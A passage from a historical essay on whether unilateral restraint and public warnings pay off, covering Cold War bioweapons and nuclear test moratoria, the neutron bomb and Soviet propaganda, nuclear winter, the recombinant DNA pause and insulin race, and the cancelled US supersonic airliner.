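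The critics' strongest point is that Western doctors had no good treatment for some of the new strains, which was a real danger. But keeping American biological weapons would not have provided a treatment, and Nixon had kept the defensive research that might. If the United States was badly prepared, it was because it spent too little on defence and knew too little about what the Soviets were doing. Destroying its own stockpile caused neither problem.

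The programme also killed Soviet citizens. In addition to the deaths at Sverdlovsk, three people died in a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk, which a former Soviet general later blamed on an open-air weapons test. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make these weapons were left badly paid or out of work, and Russia's neighbours inherited contaminated sites. By most measures the side that held back did better, but it was partly lucky, since a worse smallpox accident would have spread beyond the Soviet Union.

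### Steps that Moscow matched in 1963 and 1991

American restraint did not always end this way. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, without waiting for them to promise the same.

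The Soviet Union did not test in the atmosphere either. According to Russia Matters, the two governments agreed within ten days to set up a hotline and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within a month and a half. In the following months, each announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear material for weapons, as well as modest troop withdrawals from Central Europe, without negotiating these in detail.

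In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw the episode as a test of the theory that one side can reverse an arms race by taking a small friendly step and inviting the other to respond. The first side follows a good response with a bigger step and, as the Belfer Center explains, can reverse its step without losing much if the response is bad. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the theory, opens by arguing that arms races also consist of unilateral steps, since each side builds more whenever it learns or suspects that the other has.

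Etzioni thought the exchange slowed that autumn because it was working too well. The administration worried that Western hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected, and an election was coming. The Belfer Center adds that he overlooked further steps under President Johnson.

The speech may only have hastened an agreement that Kennedy and Khrushchev already wanted. Both had just come close to nuclear war and wanted to avoid a repeat. Khrushchev had agreed to negotiate before the speech, in which Kennedy announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. Both countries had also finished large test series the year before.

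The withdrawals of 1991 were bolder. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records that the United States would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* quotes Susan Koch, who worked on the plan at the National Security Council, as saying that a few people prepared it in three weeks. The United States encouraged the Soviets to reciprocate but did not require it for most of the measures.

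Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, including the elimination of all nuclear artillery shells. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the transcripts of the two leaders' phone calls, describes the result as "real disarmament at lightning speed". Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

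Washington acted because a failed coup in Moscow that August had left it unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and because negotiating a treaty would have taken too long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. No public warning by scientists prompted the decision, so the case bears only on the critics' third step. It shows that a rival may match restraint without being obliged to, at least when the rival is falling apart and wants to get its weapons out of restless republics.

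### Whether the other side could see

| American restraint | Could Washington check on Moscow? | What would stopping cost Moscow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Large tests, yes; small underground tests and preparations, no | New warhead designs | Matched for 34 months, then broken |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | A weapon it wanted | Treaty signed and secretly violated |
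| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, from outside the country | Little, since it could test underground | Matched, with a treaty in two months |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Hardly | Little, since it wanted many of them withdrawn | Large cuts, never fully confirmed |

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the nearest thing here to a controlled comparison. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. To tell the difference, the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. In 1961 they had reduced their demand from 20 visits a year to 12, but the Soviets would not go above three and regarded inspection as a cover for spying. The same governments, in the same summer, agreed about the tests they could see and went on with the ones they could not. (Both militaries also wanted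 to keep some kind of testing, so visibility was not the only difference.)

Germ weapons, by contrast, are extremely hard to detect, because a factory for anthrax resembles one for vaccines. After dozens of people died in Sverdlovsk, outsiders argued for more than a decade about whether the cause was a weapons plant or bad meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only from defectors.

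The withdrawals of 1991 only partly fit this pattern. As Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, they were not legally binding and the two sides could not verify them, yet both made deep cuts. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend such informal steps when formal treaties are not possible. Verification matters most when the rival is tempted to cheat, and in 1991 the temptation was small. The lack of verification mattered more later, when relations soured and American officials accused Russia of not having finished what it promised, because no one had inspection records to settle the argument.

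Even when a government can see that its rival has stopped, it will not necessarily stop too, because it also has to want what the rival is offering. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987, but the United States continued its own.

The United States detected the Soviet violation of the moratorium within hours, but it had missed the months of preparation that came before. After 1963 the American government tried to limit what Moscow could gain from another surprise by staying ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. Such readiness is expensive and easy to neglect. According to the foreword of Ogle's history, by 1985 underground testing was maintaining only a small fraction of what the country would need to test in the atmosphere again.

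## Whether open societies are more exposed to warnings than closed ones

When Nixon gave up germ weapons, he faced petitions, reporters and an uneasy Congress, while the Soviet leaders who kept theirs faced no such pressure at home. Critics of public warnings often generalise from this contrast. They argue that alarm leads to restraint in a country with a free press and elections, because frightened voters can punish a government that ignores them. An authoritarian rival, in their view, can ignore the same warning or use it against a country that heeds it.

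William Casey, who ran the CIA under Reagan, held a strong form of this view. At a Halloween party in 1984, he told guests that the worst traitors in history had done less damage than Soviet assaults on public opinion in free countries. His example was the neutron bomb, according to InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* (2018).

The claim that open societies are more exposed to warnings may mean any of three things. Warnings may not circulate in closed states, because censors block them and scientists dare not repeat them. If so, scientists there should not be working on the danger at all. Or warnings may circulate but be ignored, because nobody can make the leaders act. In that case, scientists may be hard at work on the danger, but policy will not change. Or closed states may amplify warnings abroad, frightening a rival's voters while they go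 on building weapons themselves. That should leave traces of propaganda and money, though it would be harder to tell how much these achieved.

### The neutron bomb in the newspapers

On 6 June 1977 The Washington Post reported that the United States was about to produce a battlefield nuclear weapon designed to kill people with neutrons. The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead for short-range rockets and artillery. It released more of its energy as radiation, and less as heat and blast, than the atomic warheads already in Europe. NATO could therefore use it to kill Soviet tank crews with less damage to the West German towns around them. Critics said the weapon spared property and killed people. A more serious objection was that commanders would be more willing to use a less destructive weapon, which would make nuclear war more likely.

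Little of this was secret. The Post had described such weapons in 1959, and Congress had debated them openly in the early 1960s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that without the Post's articles the army would have deployed the warheads and nobody would have noticed. He was probably right, although officials in trouble often blame reporters. In August 1977 Americans favoured building the weapon by 44 to 37 per cent, but in 1978 opposition reached 47 per cent.

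The reaction was fiercer in West Germany, where the army would have kept the weapons. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat, called the bomb a "moral obscenity", and retired officers attacked it on strategic grounds. The alarm began with a newspaper's disclosure rather than a scientist's warning of mass death, so the episode is better evidence about openness than about public warnings.

### How much Moscow achieved

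The Soviet Union joined the campaign against the neutron bomb, and the weapon dominated Soviet media commentary from 25 July to 14 August 1977. The World Peace Council, which Moscow controlled, announced a week of action, and sympathetic groups protested in cities from Istanbul to Lima. In January 1978 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Western leaders warning that the weapon threatened détente. In March the Dutch Communist Party, with Soviet help, organised a forum in Amsterdam that included a march of some 40,000 people.

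American agencies disagreed about who had started it. CIA analysts wrote in September 1977 that Moscow had taken the initiative and then made a largely Soviet effort look like a general public reaction (study in CIA, *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978*, 1978). State Department analysts, looking back in 1981, thought Moscow had begun its massive campaign only after seeing how strongly West Germans felt (report in the Reagan Library folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*).

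The dates support the State Department's view. The Soviet surge came seven weeks after the Post's story and four days after Bahr's article, and by the CIA's own count Soviet coverage in early July was insignificant. The CIA also had a reason to stress Soviet skill. It sent the study to a congressional subcommittee looking into the agency's relations with the media, and an official noted that showing what the Soviets could do "helps our cause".

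The State Department analysts also wrote that Soviet propagandists could not interest Western audiences in American cruise missiles, which worried Moscow more than neutron bombs did, even by repeatedly mentioning the two weapons together. In 1977, at least, the Soviet Union could intensify a fear Europeans already had but could not choose what they feared.

Reagan and Casey said that Moscow had spent about $100 million on the campaign. The State Department later said the figure included subsidies to Western European communist parties and front groups, advertisements and travel, according to a 1981 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. Moscow would presumably have paid many of those subsidies anyway. A former Soviet diplomat told InsideHook that he doubted the figure. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, made a much weaker and more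 believable claim than Casey's, writing that the operation had shaped Carter's thinking "to some extent".

### Carter's deferral and Reagan's reversal

Carter had never been comfortable with the neutron bomb. He wanted the European allies to commit to accepting it before he committed to producing it, but they wanted him to decide first. By March 1978 negotiators had worked out a compromise, but Carter found the allies' assurances vague and cancelled the meeting at which NATO was to announce it. He decided not to produce the bomb at all, but after much argument with his stunned advisers he deferred production instead. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, a thesis based on declassified documents, concludes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. Protest had helped create those disadvantages, so publicity was probably one cause of the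 decision, along with Carter's conscience and the allies' evasions.

On paper, this restraint was conditional. Carter announced the deferral on 7 April in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), saying that his final decision would depend on how much restraint the Soviet Union showed in its arms programmes and deployments. Meanwhile the Defense Department would modernise the warheads so that it could add the neutron components later.

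Carter did not say what Moscow had to do. NATO was most worried about the SS-20, a new Soviet missile with several warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviets refused to consider limiting it, and their state news agency said the missile had no relation to the neutron bomb. Brezhnev instead offered a mutual ban on neutron weapons. Carter replied that the offer meant nothing, since nobody was threatening the Soviet Union with huge tank armies. Six months after the deferral, The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* described NATO as still waiting for either a Soviet response or a decision from Carter. A condition this vague is hard for a rival to meet, and the side that set it has no clear point at which to walk away.

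Reagan ended the 40-month deferral of neutron warheads in August 1981 by ordering their production, but he kept them in storage in the United States and asked no ally for a commitment. During the deferral, NATO still had its older nuclear warheads, so Soviet commanders could not count on a safe advance. The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s, but it had begun before the deferral and gave no sign that a neutron bomb would have stopped it.

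Moscow's clearest gain was a quarrel within NATO. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had privately persuaded his cabinet to support the neutron weapon and was deeply embarrassed when Carter backed out, but he still endorsed Reagan's decision three years later. Critics can fairly claim that alarm in open societies led to restraint that Moscow did not match, but they have much less evidence that Moscow gained a military advantage from it. Open societies also do not all respond alike. France, which had a free press too, began producing a neutron weapon in 1982 and cancelled it only in 1986.

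### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American disarmament analyst, proposed a nuclear freeze in 1979. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, quoted in *The SDI*, called for mutual restraint, asking both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* presented the freeze as a Soviet campaign to secure military superiority by persuading Americans to abandon new weapons. The FBI investigated, and in March 1983 Florida congressman Bill Young had its report printed in the Congressional Record. The report contains plenty of evidence of Soviet effort. The American Communist Party took instructions and money from Moscow. Two of its national leaders, who were also officials of the US Peace Council, attended executive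 meetings of the committee organising the New York demonstration, and one of them ran the logistics. They pressed the committee to criticise only American weapons, and it agreed to direct its criticism mainly at Washington. KGB officers also gathered personal information on activists they might recruit.

But the FBI did not believe that the Soviets dominated or controlled the movement. It thought most of the demonstrators belonged to independent groups and had come because they were worried about nuclear weapons. It also found the effect of the Soviet work extremely hard to assess, because Moscow was encouraging what the activists already wanted.

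People on both sides used this evidence selectively. Young told the House that the report was evidence of Soviet success. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, had testified that KGB officers were telling their contacts to pay serious attention to the antiwar movement. White House staff quoted this to Reagan in support of his public statements, in a note the Reagan Library files as *Soviet Influence in the Peace Movement*. But Time's *The KGB* reported that O'Malley had also said the KGB had not manipulated the movement "significantly". His testimony supports Reagan's claim that the Soviets were trying to manipulate the movement, but not the larger claim that they were succeeding.

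The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. The White House set up a group to counter its influence on public opinion, and NATO deployed new American missiles in Europe despite protests by hundreds of thousands of people. In this case, widespread alarm led to very little restraint, even with a free press and elections.

The two sides differed in whom they allowed to protest. Western European peace groups planned a conference in West Berlin for May 1983 that would hold both blocs responsible for the arms race. The Soviet bloc's official peace organisations refused to attend. The FBI cited a German newspaper's report that East Germany had arrested twelve pacifists who had applied for permission to go.

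### Nuclear winter

In 1983 American scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause deadly cold. Soviet scientists took up the problem at once, and Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the effect with a global atmospheric model. The journalist Andrew Revkin reported that Aleksandrov had been allowed to run an atmospheric model on a Cray supercomputer in Colorado, which was far more advanced than any computer in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government plainly knew of the warning, since its own scientists were helping to develop it.

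The Soviet government also used the warning as propaganda. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* reports that Soviet officials publicly described the effects as certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted to substantial uncertainty. The report saw little chance that the research would lead to major cuts in the Soviet arsenal, partly because the evidence was not yet convincing, but more because Soviet leaders saw no sign of the United States changing its own weapons programmes in response. A government that waits for its rival to act on a warning is behaving like a player in a trust dilemma, and this behaviour is not specific to authoritarian governments.

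Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said that the KGB had invented nuclear winter and had ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to produce a frightening report that would stop NATO from basing Pershing missiles in West Germany. The writer Matt Ridley, who treats the story as a possibility, notes that Tretyakov relied on what colleagues told him and on research at a Russian spy school. *Comrade J*, a 2007 book about Tretyakov, made the claim widely known. An FBI white paper later repeated it as fact, which the blog post *Higher education and national security* (2011) criticizes. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* also says that the theory came from the KGB, and warns that the Kremlin plans to revive it.

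Soviet scientists contributed little of their own, which is a reason to doubt Tretyakov's claim that the KGB planted the idea. They took their war scenarios and smoke estimates from Western studies and added simulations of how the atmosphere would circulate. Their results were therefore not the independent confirmation that Soviet spokesmen claimed. Aleksandrov cannot help settle whether the KGB was responsible, because he vanished in Madrid in March 1985.

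The Soviet Union therefore seems to have amplified the idea of nuclear winter without inventing it. The idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argues that political interests seem to have influenced both the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them.

### The scientists who reached Gorbachev

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes the best case against the premise in *Unarmed Forces*, a study covering the period from Khrushchev to the early 1990s. He argues that the scientists and doctors who campaigned across the Cold War divide influenced Soviet policy on arms control and disarmament, although many observers think they achieved next to nothing. A reviewer in Physics Today, in a piece also titled *Unarmed Forces*, found the argument powerful, even though institutions in both countries were inclined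 to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

If Evangelista is right, scientists can find it easier to change policy in a closed state than in an open one. In a democracy, they can reach millions of people but must then win over a legislature, the armed services and a president. Scientists in a centralised state can reach hardly anyone, but if they reach the leader, there may be nobody to block the policy.

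The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov was in this position. He had been meeting American scientists to discuss arms control. In December 1984 he accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he afterwards became a close adviser. Gorbachev took power in March 1985. His first nuclear arms control initiative was a unilateral halt to Soviet underground tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

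The halt was due to end that December, but Gorbachev extended it. In March 1986 he promised to continue it until the next American test. The United States tested that month and again in April. Moscow then declared itself free to resume testing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*, but it did not resume, and in August Gorbachev extended the halt to 1 January 1987. Like Carter's deferral, the halt became unilateral in practice although its stated terms were conditional.

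Some Soviet citizens apparently wanted less restraint than their leader did. According to a document in the Reagan Library, Gorbachev twice went on television to reassure people who had written that halting nuclear tests was risky while the Americans kept testing. Officials may have picked the letters to make him look bold. If the letters were genuine, a leader who did not have to win elections found it easier to hold back, the opposite of what we would expect if open societies were more exposed to warnings.

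### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The halt also led to an agreement for American and Soviet scientists to jointly monitor the two countries' main test sites. Earlier Soviet governments had resisted such monitoring. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed the arrangement in the spring of 1986. Velikhov, who had just returned from the damaged reactor at Chernobyl, signed for the Soviet Academy of Sciences and urged the Americans to come in about a month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

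Cochran's group quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, and by July university seismologists were watching the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan with portable instruments. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), an account by a participant, describes how they took their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no tests, to a scientists' conference in Moscow. Velikhov had organised the conference, which included a session with Gorbachev, to show Soviet leaders that the world was paying attention to their moratorium. Foreign publicity therefore gave him an argument to use within his own government.

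Gorbachev also had a strategic motive. A test ban would have stopped the underground tests that the United States was using to develop an X-ray laser for Reagan's planned missile defences. Time suggested that fear of this programme had made the Kremlin more flexible about verification. That fear may well explain why Gorbachev wanted a ban, but it is a weaker explanation for why he let a private American group set up instruments near a secret site, particularly since, as Time noted, stations outside the country could already detect most explosions. Velikhov's part in that decision is much easier to trace, though several of the people who have described it were involved themselves and may overrate their influence.

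The United States refused to join the halt, which a State Department spokesman said would not serve American or allied security. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, provided the Soviets also held back, but the measure did not become law. Christopher Paine, who devised it, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he made it reciprocal to avoid the usual charge of unilateral disarmament. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in December Moscow complained of 24 American tests during the Soviet halt and said it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely".

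By then senior Soviet officials had already recommended resuming testing after the first American test of the new year (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986), and the Soviet Union did so in February 1987. It had gone nearly 19 months without testing, and there is little sign that the United States gained a lasting advantage.

### Which version survives

Warnings reached the Soviet Union even though it was a closed state. Its scientists worked on nuclear winter, met their American colleagues and advised its leader. The Soviet government ignored warnings in some decisions, including the one to expand its germ weapons programme, but its test moratorium shows that it did not always do so. Ignoring warnings also does little to set closed states apart, since the American government kept testing and deployed its missiles in Europe despite large protests.

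The claim that rivals can amplify warnings more easily in open societies holds up. Moscow spread alarm about American weapons in countries where people were free to protest, while its allies arrested people who wanted to protest against both sides. The West had no equally easy way to stir up Soviet voters. But Soviet propagandists needed an alarm that already existed, and the restraint they could most plausibly claim to have helped cause was a 40-month deferral that Carter had other reasons to order. A free press exposes a government to more pressure but doesn't ensure that it gives way.

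Evangelista's counterexample depends heavily on one leader. If the Politburo had chosen someone else in 1985, Velikhov might have had nobody to persuade. He also worked largely through private advice, so his success is better evidence for the influence of contact between scientists than for that of public warnings. The Soviet case also suggests that official statements are a poor guide to what a closed government believes. Soviet officials sounded surer about nuclear winter in public than their scientists were in private. A government can hide concern as easily as doubt, so hostile comments in Chinese state media about Western AI warnings reveal little about what scientists are telling China's leaders.

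## What restraint cost in genetic engineering, supersonic flight and stem cell research

Civilian technologies are easier to value than the Soviet Union's anthrax stocks, which nobody can price because the country never sold them or used them in a war. Companies report sales, governments publish their losses and journals date every paper. Those records show what the United States lost by holding back in three cases. Scientists' warnings played a part in the first two, genetic engineering and supersonic flight. The third, a limit on federal money for stem cell research, had an ethical motive, but economists have measured its effects unusually well.

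### The pause in gene splicing

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to splice a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which would then copy it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread untreatable infections or cancer. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they lacked in nature, or insert DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed although they had as much to lose from a pause as anyone.

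No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary good practice, to P4, which resembled a military germ warfare laboratory. The guidelines were binding on institutions that took NIH money but voluntary for private companies.

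Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued on both sides. In July 1976 the city council asked for a halt to all P3 and P4 gene splicing in the city. A panel of residents recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards, and the council wrote these into law in February 1977, ending the halt after seven months.

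Few public warnings have had as clear an effect as the one about genetic engineering. Nobody had fallen ill, the experiments were promising, and the scientists who stopped gave their reasons at the time. They knew how to do the work they were postponing, so this was real restraint. Foreign biologists mostly observed the pause too, and Britain then wrote its own rules. The Soviet germ weapons programme apparently did not pause, but the United States had already given up such weapons, so American biologists lost no military race by waiting.

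Stern (1995) points out in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that related work continued during the pause. At Harvard, Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam found a way to sequence DNA about ten times faster than before, which later won Gilbert a share of a Nobel Prize. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Har Gobind Khorana's team finished building an artificial gene from chemicals, a job that had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years.

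### Three attempts at human insulin

At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from cattle and pigs. A bacterium carrying the human gene could make human insulin cheaply, and three groups were soon trying to do this. Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another in San Francisco. The third was Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the venture capitalist Bob Swanson.

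The university groups copied natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, from pancreatic cells, used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA, and spliced the DNA into bacteria. Genentech instead paid Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to assemble the gene from commercially available chemicals. Itakura had improved on Khorana's technique so much that work that had taken years took him weeks.

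The rules depended on the method. Anyone who spliced natural human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and there were very few of these, most of them military. The NIH guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. The distinction made some sense because DNA from human tissue might contain a hidden virus, whereas a chemist knows every unit of a gene he has built. The university groups could practise on rat genes in a P3 laboratory, but even that caused delays. In January 1977 the San Francisco group tried to clone the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Rutter stopped the work when he found out, and the group had to repeat it that spring with a different carrier. They published the second experiment without mentioning the first.

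Gilbert's group also had to deal with the Cambridge halt. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that he had been using MIT's P3 laboratory for a year because Harvard's was still unfinished. In July 1978 his group finally produced bacteria that made rat proinsulin, a modified form of insulin.

To work on the human gene, Gilbert and three colleagues went to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment, to use a P4 laboratory for a month. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with "a laboratory in a kit", showering on the way in and out, and having gas masks available in case of an alarm. The attempt failed. According to Stern, something had contaminated their source material while they were preparing for the journey, and they discovered this too late in the month to start again.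 Alex Ullrich of the San Francisco group took his work to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, because the French containment rules were slightly looser. He also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the way.

Genentech's scientists could do their cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. On 24 August 1978, they used bacteria to produce human insulin at City of Hope.

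### How much the rules decided

Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* notes that more extensive legal restrictions hampered the Harvard team. Two groups had to carry delicate materials across the Atlantic, and both groups' materials were spoiled. Stern thinks that if the Porton Down experiment had worked, Gilbert might have made human insulin about when Genentech did.

He would have struggled to do it much sooner. His group had rat proinsulin only in July, so even with permission to start on the human gene at home the next day, he would have had less than two months to beat Genentech. The Cambridge halt may have set him back more than the trip to England, since seven extra months would have given him a real chance of beating Genentech. But he also lost time for a reason unrelated to safety. Universities, unlike Genentech, have to train people as well as get results, and until the end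 of 1977 he left a key part of the project to a graduate student whose approach was not working. A more experienced researcher, Lydia Villa-Komaroff, then took over, and the group succeeded within six months.

Genentech was also much closer to a product. Its team had made insulin's two chains separately, then joined them. They had built in a chemical link that let them cut the insulin away from the bacterial protein attached to it. Gilbert had no reliable way to harvest insulin from his bacteria, and he had not designed his system for high yields. If he had won at Porton Down, he would have received the scientific credit but still been well behind Genentech in bringing insulin to market.

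Genentech chose its method partly because of the rules, which makes it harder to credit its success to the method instead of the rules. Stern lists avoiding costly regulation among the main features of the company's strategy. But the university groups had their own reason to work with natural genes: they could learn from them how cells control insulin production. Rutter dismissed Genentech's route as "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge". He and Gilbert would probably have made the same choice without the NIH rules. The rules therefore deprived Gilbert of a fair chance of finishing level, and may have encouraged Genentech in a choice it had other reasons to make, but they do not explain why it won the market.

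Genentech did gain a valuable royalty agreement with Eli Lilly, which began selling the insulin as Humulin after regulators approved it in 1982. By 1995 Humulin accounted for more than 60 per cent of American insulin sales. Critics of warnings can cite this as a case where a competitor profited from someone else's precautions. But they usually have a reckless rival in mind, and Genentech used the method that the rules treated as less dangerous. One of its founders had also signed the letter asking for a pause.

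### Where the industry ended up

The first major relaxation of the NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979, two and a half years after they were issued and less than five months after Genentech's success. University researchers isolated and sequenced the natural human insulin gene later that year. By the early 1980s most gene splicing needed no special laboratory.

The strictest rules therefore lasted just long enough to affect the insulin race, but not long enough to move the industry abroad. In 1981, Time's *Shaping Life in the Lab* described Genentech as the leading gene-splicing company, with 200 employees and half a dozen products on offer. Biogen, which Gilbert helped found, began in Geneva but opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982. Cambridge had earlier halted the research, but it later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres.

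The United States paused and regulated the research and still led the industry. Other countries' restraint helped, since a foreign laboratory with no rules might have made more progress in those years. It also helped that the scientists had asked for a pause in specific experiments, and that officials loosened the rules once experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared.

### Congress and the supersonic airliner

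In the 1960s, the supersonic airliner looked at least as valuable a prize as insulin proved to be. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together, and President Kennedy committed the United States to building its own airliner the following June. American officials turned down a British offer to share the work because they wanted a larger and faster aircraft (American Heritage, 2000). They chose a Boeing design with wings that swung back in flight, but Boeing abandoned it in 1968 because it was too heavy to carry a profitable load. Concorde was then due to enter service in 1972 and the American aircraft in 1978. Sixteen airlines, many of them American, held options on 74 Concordes.

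Opposition to supersonic airliners began with their noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, and at close range it can break windows. Suisman writes in *The Great Boomdoggle* that Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical engineer, led the early campaign almost alone. Lundberg was objecting to a nuisance, but the warning about ozone was closer to one of catastrophe. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a congressional committee that a fleet of supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Supporters of the project ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs.

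The House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 on 18 March to end funding, and the Senate agreed six days later, by 51 to 46. In May the Nixon administration tried to revive the project, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported.

It is hard to say how much the ozone warning influenced these votes. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, did not publish the paper that made scientists take the problem seriously until August, after Congress had decided. Suisman thinks sonic booms were the key to the opponents' victory. HistoryNet says the Senate debate was mostly about whether the aircraft made economic sense, and that most senators concluded it did not. Both could be right, because the votes were so close. Six members changing sides would have reversed the House's first vote, and three would have reversed the Senate's. McDonald's testimony, like every other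 argument against the aircraft, could therefore have mattered even if it persuaded very few people.

Cancelling the supersonic transport was unilateral restraint, because the United States could have kept funding it and Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. Many Americans expected to suffer for the decision. The project's supporters pointed out that the government had already spent about $1 billion and that 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink.

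### What the rivals got for their money

Manufacturers in Britain and France spent £1,126 million developing Concorde, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1981). A later answer divides this into £574 million in Britain and £552 million in France, and adds £77 million spent at British government research establishments (Hansard, 1982). The original estimate was £70 million (*Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on*, 2019). Only 16 production aircraft were built, so development cost about as much per aircraft, ignoring inflation, as the original estimate for the whole project.

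Concorde sales did not cover the cost of building the aircraft. Hansard (1980) records that by the end of 1979 British manufacturers had spent £366 million on production and received £146 million, or 40 per cent of that, from selling aircraft, engines and spares. The French had spent 3,386 million francs and received 1,552 million, or 46 per cent. Neither country had anything left from sales to put towards development costs.

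Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought Concorde. Each took seven, with considerable subsidies, according to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy it in 1973. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned more fuel than a Boeing 747, which could carry up to 452. The 1973 oil crisis made that fuel use a bigger disadvantage.

The Soviet Union's Tu-144 was the first supersonic airliner to fly, but it carried passengers only from November 1977 until a crash in May 1978, according to EncycloReader, and no foreign airline bought it. There seems to be no reliable public figure for its cost.

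Goldwater was wrong about the next ten years. Boeing had begun the 747 as a stopgap until the supersonic aircraft was ready, but it made the company the leader in long-distance travel. Europe eventually produced a serious rival in Airbus, and Concorde arguably taught British and French engineers to work together. But Airbus succeeded by selling subsonic airliners, which its founders could have built without first spending a billion pounds on Concorde.

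The campaign that helped stop the American supersonic airliner also reduced what its rivals could gain. Public anger about sonic booms led governments to restrict supersonic flight to the oceans, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde's makers had ignored the complaints, but the airlines they hoped to sell to could not. A warning can therefore restrain a rival who does not believe it if the technology is a product sold to the public, but not if it is a secret weapon.

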